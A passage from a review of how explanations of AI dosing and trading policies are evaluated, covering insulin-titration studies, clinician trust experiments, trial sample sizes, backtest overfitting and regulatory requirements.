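Two studies from 2026 show how much the evidence for an explanation can vary, even for the same drug. In *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management*, Taku, Gupta and Singhal (2026) trained a reinforcement learning agent on eight weeks of records from 12 people with type 1 diabetes. The agent chooses among a few fixed doses of insulin and earns a higher reward when blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The researchers trained it for only ten episodes because they had limited computing power, and they suggest at least 300 for future work.

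They describe SHAP and LIME as ways to explain the agent's dose recommendations, but their charts explain a forecast of the patient's glucose. This is the same mistake as in the two-drug example. The chart may show that a large meal raises the forecast a great deal, but it doesn't show why the agent would choose 1 unit of insulin over 1.5.

One LIME chart, for a forecast of 148.7 mg/dL, shows the meal raising the forecast by 8.27 and the insulin dose raising it by 2.90, although insulin lowers glucose. Taku and colleagues suggest that a delay in insulin's effect explains this. Or the model may have learned to associate insulin with rising glucose because people usually take insulin when they eat. LIME could also be wrong about the model. Taku and colleagues could have checked this by changing only the dose and rerunning the model to see whether its forecast rose, but they report no such test.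 They also did not show the charts to clinicians, so their claim that explanations can improve clinicians' trust is untested.

In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) used records from 1,275 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, plus 292 from two other hospitals. They present their dosing model as deep learning, not reinforcement learning, although they cite *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) for the model.

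Their explanations extend Shapley values to give credit to pairs of inputs as well as single ones. A regression estimates the credit, and doctors helped to add medical rules to it. In outline, the program looks for the explanation that minimises

$$\text{error in matching the model's doses}+\sum_k\lambda_k\,(\text{breach of medical rule }k)$$

where a larger λ makes a rule more expensive to break. One rule discourages explanations in which rising glucose lowers the recommended dose. Doctors reviewed the results and the engineers adjusted the rules until the doctors agreed that the explanations made medical sense.

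The rules can hide a fault in the model because they change the explanation without changing the model. In one case, doctors had cut a patient's lunchtime insulin from 6 units to 3 the day before, and the glucose reading after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. According to the original explanation, this combination lowered the new dose. He and colleagues call that wrong because the combination should raise the dose, as it does in the explanation produced with the added rule. But if the model really was lowering the dose for that reason, the original explanation had exposed a dangerous fault and the corrected one hid it. The rule may instead have improved the explanation if the original was a poor estimate. Altering the two records and rerunning the model would help show which is true, but He and colleagues don't report doing so.

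The researchers judged other methods in the same way. SHAP found no significant link between a patient's age and the dose, and they counted this against SHAP because age should matter medically. But the model may have made little use of age. They also shuffled the model's inputs to see which ones mattered. This test confirmed that earlier insulin doses were important, but it doesn't show whether the added rules made individual explanations more faithful.

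Three endocrinologists compared the original and final explanations for 40 cases, half of them from the other hospitals, without knowing which version they were reading. They first named the three factors they considered most important for each dose. The share of these factors that appeared in the explanation's top ten rose from 58.6 to 80.6 per cent, and the share of items with the right factor, direction and size rose from 52.5 to 74.3 per cent. This is careful evidence that the explanations are plausible, but some improvement was to be expected because the rules came from medical knowledge.

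Eight clinicians then chose doses for 40 patients, and the researchers compared their choices with those of an expert panel.

| Measure | No AI | Dose only | Dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (units of insulin) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Confidence (1 to 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The clinicians were significantly more accurate with the dose and explanation than with no AI. However, adding the explanation to the dose only reduced the average error from 1.01 to 0.89 units, and that difference was not significant. He and colleagues conclude that the dose alone contributed little and that explanations may sometimes be indispensable. The averages don't support this, because showing the dose reduced the error by 0.13 units, about as much as the further 0.12 from adding the explanation.

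Even the 0.12 may not be due to the explanation. Every clinician saw the three displays in the same order, at least a week apart, with the same 40 patients each time. They had already chosen doses for each patient twice before the explanations appeared. He and colleagues acknowledge that this may have had a minor effect. They also report that explanations significantly raised senior clinicians' confidence but improved their accuracy only modestly, which would be a problem if it also happened with bad advice.

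The most original part of the study used ten cases with faulty explanations, made by shuffling the contributions among the inputs. The benefit of the explanations shrank or reversed, especially for junior clinicians. This suggests that clinicians were responding to the content of the explanations and not just to the presence of a chart. But the benefit score combines accuracy with confidence, so it doesn't show how much worse the clinicians' doses became. The researchers also left the recommended doses unchanged, so they didn't test whether a good explanation helps clinicians catch a dangerous dose.

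### What reviews of clinical studies find

The uncertain benefit in He and colleagues' study is fairly typical. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) reviewed 13 studies of whether explanations improved the performance of clinicians using AI. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that explanations made performance worse. This count doesn't account for the studies' size or quality, and some of the six may have been too small to detect a benefit, but it gives no reason to assume that adding an explanation will help.

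Effects on trust were just as mixed. Four studies found an increase, three a decrease and three no effect. Some of the decreases occurred when the AI explained incorrect advice, as one would want. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, describe the aim as enough trust for clinicians to use a system, but not so much that they defer to it when it is wrong. Researchers can't distinguish appropriate trust from excessive trust if they test only correct advice.

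In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (2026), Brown, Oguss and colleagues asked 39 nurses and physicians to rate three kinds of explanation for a model that predicts when a hospital patient will deteriorate. Feature attributions did best at raising trust in the model and understanding of it. But the model rated all five patients as high risk, and an expert had checked beforehand that clinicians would agree, so any increase in trust would look like a success. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (2026), a review of professionals' opinions, found that they considered explanations useful but that many had trouble interpreting them, particularly SHAP values, which are a type of feature attribution.

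Rahman (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, reports interviews with 14 intensive care clinicians who saw two methods give different explanations for the same alert. The disagreement didn't worry them much as long as the alert was accurate. That is reasonable when the alert is known to be accurate, as it was in these examples. At the bedside, clinicians don't yet know whether an alert is accurate, and conflicting explanations might be their only warning that it isn't.

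Few of these findings concern what happens to patients. The outcomes listed in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) are clinicians' understanding, trust, preferences and decisions, and whether they can act on the explanation. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) examined 82 studies in which people used explanations from a real AI model. They concluded that the practical value of explanations has not yet been validated enough in real settings. They had excluded 84 of 274 papers on healthcare applications because these didn't include an evaluation with users.

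*Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 studies of models that predict outcomes for intensive care patients with sepsis. Of these, 64 included explanations, but only three tested a model prospectively, on new patients as they arrived. The reviewers judged 45 of the studies to have a high risk of bias. These models only predict outcomes, so a reinforcement learning policy that recommends treatments would need even more testing.

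### From old records to new patients

Most reinforcement learning policies in medicine begin with old patient records, and many go no further. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance* (2026) describes a policy for prescribing herbal medicine and calls it hypothesis-generating, because the estimated benefit depends on a model of the reward and on treatments that patients rarely received. Researchers can still use old records to test whether an explanation is faithful.

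Simulation comes next. A computer model of patients can show what happens if someone follows the policy for days, and a simulated ward lets researchers show doctors dangerous advice without harming anyone. Researchers should also compare doctors with and without explanations in simulation before repeating the experiment on a real ward.

The researchers can then run the agent silently. It receives live hospital data and produces advice and explanations for current patients, but the doctors treating them see neither. This reveals problems that don't appear in tidy records, such as a laboratory result that arrives two hours late. Researchers can check whether the explanation changes sharply when someone corrects a mistyped value. They can also collect the agent's mistakes and the accompanying explanations for later experiments with doctors.

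A small live study follows, in which doctors see the advice and remain responsible for the treatment. Under DECIDE-AI, a 2022 reporting guideline for this early stage, researchers should describe the users and their training, how the system fitted into their work, when and why users departed from its recommendations, and any errors or harm. A study of explanations should also report exactly what the display contained, how often doctors opened it and whether it changed during the study. A randomised trial comes last, and CONSORT-AI (2020) sets out what it should report. These guidelines make studies easier to judge, but a fully reported study can still lack the comparison group it needs. In *Beyond Prediction*, Perera, Habib and colleagues (2025) reviewed 246 articles on reinforcement learning in health care. They did not formally assess the articles' quality because they found no established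 reporting standards for such work.

Wang and colleagues took a reinforcement learning agent for insulin through most of this sequence.

| Stage | Patients | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Past records | 12,981 | Doses differed from doctors' doses by 1.10 units on average in the main test |
| Comparison with 15 physicians on past cases | 40 | Average error of 1.18 units, against 1.46 for junior and 0.95 for senior physicians |
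| Bedside evaluation | 20 | Doctors adopted 77.5% of its regimens at the second review |
| Five-day trial | 16 | Doctors adopted 90.2% of its advice, and mean glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L |

The last result is encouraging, but the trial had no comparison group. Patients admitted to hospital to control their glucose would probably improve under any competent doctor.

Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, ran a proper comparison for a related system, which they don't describe as reinforcement learning. They randomly assigned 149 patients in three hospitals to doses chosen by the system and reviewed by physicians, or to doses chosen by senior physicians. Glucose was in the target range 76.4 per cent of the time with the system and 73.6 per cent without it. The 95 per cent interval for the difference was −2.7 to 8.0 percentage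 points, above the limit of −6 they had set in advance for calling the system no worse. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (2026), a review of randomised trials that includes this one, warns that "AI-assisted" covers many different kinds of program. Success with one program is therefore weak evidence that another will work.

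Both trials tested the doses, but neither reports a comparison between physicians who saw explanations and physicians who saw the same doses without them. Physicians adopted 752 of the 760 recommendations in Ying and colleagues' trial, so explanations could hardly have raised acceptance. The eight rejections are far too few to show whether physicians could catch a bad dose.

The system that He and colleagues describe comes closer. One of the hospitals has run it since December 2022, and physicians can click a button to see the ten most important items behind a dose. But the published experiment used stored cases, and the paper doesn't present the model as reinforcement learning. There still seems to be no prospective test of a reinforcement learning treatment policy that isolates the effect of its explanations. A hospital with such a button could run one fairly easily by turning the button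 off for a random half of its physicians.

### How many doctors a trial needs

Suppose doctors accept 30 per cent of unsafe advice without an explanation, and researchers hope that an explanation will reduce this to 20 per cent. They want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, each group needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}=\frac{7.84\times0.37}{0.01}\approx290$$

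independent decisions about unsafe advice. If the fall were only from 30 to 25 per cent, each group would need about 1,250.

Decisions by the same doctor aren't independent, because some doctors accept almost everything and others almost nothing. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike one doctor's decisions are, from 0 (no more alike than decisions by different doctors) to 1 (identical). If each doctor makes m decisions, researchers multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With six decisions per doctor and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5, so each group needs about 435 decisions from 73 doctors.

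All six of those decisions must involve unsafe advice. In the Imperial simulation, each of the 38 doctors saw only two unsafe recommendations. With two per doctor, the multiplier falls to 1.1, but each group needs 160 doctors, or 320 in total.

The trial must also show that doctors haven't started to reject good advice. Suppose they normally accept 70 per cent of safe recommendations, and the researchers want to rule out a fall of more than 10 points. If the explanation has no real effect on these decisions, the trial needs about 330 independent decisions per group. With six decisions per doctor and the same correlation, it needs about 495 decisions, or 83 doctors, per group, which is more than it needs to test whether doctors catch unsafe advice.

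Researchers also have to choose how often the advice is wrong. If one recommendation in 50 is hazardous, as with the AI Clinician, a doctor would have to treat about 300 patients to see six hazardous recommendations. Researchers could therefore run the main experiment with frequent mistakes and a smaller one with a realistic rate, to test whether doctors are less watchful when mistakes are rare.

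An effect on deaths would be much harder to detect than an effect on decisions. If 2 per cent of recommendations are hazardous and an explanation prevents doctors from accepting a tenth of those, it changes one decision in 500. Most of those changes wouldn't determine whether a patient lived, so a trial of ordinary size could show no effect on mortality even if the explanation were very useful.

### Why managers can't wait for profits

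Profits look like an easier outcome to measure than survival, because a fund knows its return every day. But returns vary so much that skill takes years to show. Let S be the annual Sharpe ratio, or excess return divided by its volatility. After T years, the expected t-statistic, which measures how clearly the average differs from zero, is roughly

$$t\approx S\sqrt{T}$$

A fund with a respectable Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs (1.96 / 0.5)² ≈ 15 years of returns for its expected t-statistic to reach 1.96. Even then, it has only about an even chance of a significant result, and an 80 per cent chance would take about 31 years. Guan and Liu's PPO agent had a Sharpe ratio of 2.11 over 14 months of trading, which gives a rough 95 per cent interval of 0.3 to 3.9.

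These figures measure only whether the policy makes money. To test whether an explanation increases profits, a firm would have to compare the returns of managers who see it with those of managers who don't. The difference would probably be smaller than the policy's entire return.

Researchers can backtest a policy on twenty years of prices in an afternoon, without waiting for live results. They can also try hundreds of policies and keep the best, which is how backtest overfitting arises. Suppose they test 100 independent policies on five years of data, and each has a true Sharpe ratio of zero. Each estimated ratio has a standard error of about 1/√5 = 0.45, and the best of the 100 estimates will on average be about 2.5 standard errors above zero, or about 1.1. A perfectly faithful explanation of the best policy could name the indicators it trades on, and a manager could easily mistake them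 for the source of a profit that was due to luck. Developers should report how many policies they tried and keep some data untouched until they have chosen one.

Even a well-run backtest measures performance in a market that may no longer exist. A policy trained while interest rates were falling may have learned to buy heavily indebted companies, and it may lose money when rates rise. The firm will probably retrain the policy several times in 15 years, so the manager wouldn't be testing the same policy throughout, and each new version's explanations would need to be checked again. Even without retraining, a chart of each input's average importance in the old market may not describe the policy's decisions in the new one, because the policy now receives different inputs.

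Backtests also usually assume that the agent can trade at the recorded prices. In practice, a large order pushes the price up as the fund buys and down as it sells. By a common rule of thumb, the price moves by roughly the stock's daily volatility times the square root of the order's fraction of that day's trading volume. If the volatility is 2 per cent and the order makes up a tenth of the volume, the price moves by about 0.6 per cent, so a trade predicted to gain 0.3 per cent would lose money. In paper trading, the market equivalent of silent running, the agent makes decisions on live prices without placing orders. This protects against overfitting to the past, but it therefore can't reveal price impact.

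Testing whether managers can detect faulty policies is more practical. Researchers could train some sound policies and some with planted faults. One agent might receive prices scaled by a future closing price, as may have happened in one of the portfolio studies. Another might ignore the penalty for risk, or base all its trades on a single company's share price. Managers would review each policy's backtest and holdings, with a random half also seeing explanations, and then decide whether to approve it.

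Because the researchers planted the faults, they know which policies are faulty without waiting for market results. The earlier sample sizes apply here too. If explanations reduced the approval of faulty policies from 30 to 20 per cent, and each manager reviewed six faulty ones, the trial would need 73 managers per group. The managers would also have to review sound policies, since one who rejected everything would catch every fault. Recruiting 146 professional managers would be expensive, but easier than waiting 15 years.

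### What regulators ask of explanations

Medical regulators want explanations mainly so that someone can question the advice. The 21st Century Cures Act, an American law of 2016, excludes some clinical decision software from the definition of a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. In 2021, American, Canadian and British regulators published shared principles for medical devices that use machine learning, under which developers should consider how the human and the AI perform together. The with-and-without experiment would measure this directly, but the principles don't require it.

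The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. Once these duties apply, such systems must be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and the people who oversee them must be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on a machine automatically. He and colleagues go further, saying that EU data protection law requires an interpretation of an algorithm's decision before patient care. This seems too strong, because that law's main provisions on automated decisions cover decisions made without meaningful human involvement, whereas a doctor who reviews each dose makes the final decision.

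Bank regulators address explanations through model risk, the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or misused. In guidance issued in 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency asked American banks to have models challenged by informed people who did not build them, to check that each model's design was sound, and to compare its output with what happened. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's 2023 principles include explainability among the factors a bank may consider when judging how complex, and therefore how risky, a model is. Explanations can help a reviewer challenge a model, but neither document prescribes SHAP or any other method, or sets a score that an explanation must reach. Both documents are written for banks, so an independent fund manager with a trading agent may not have to follow them.
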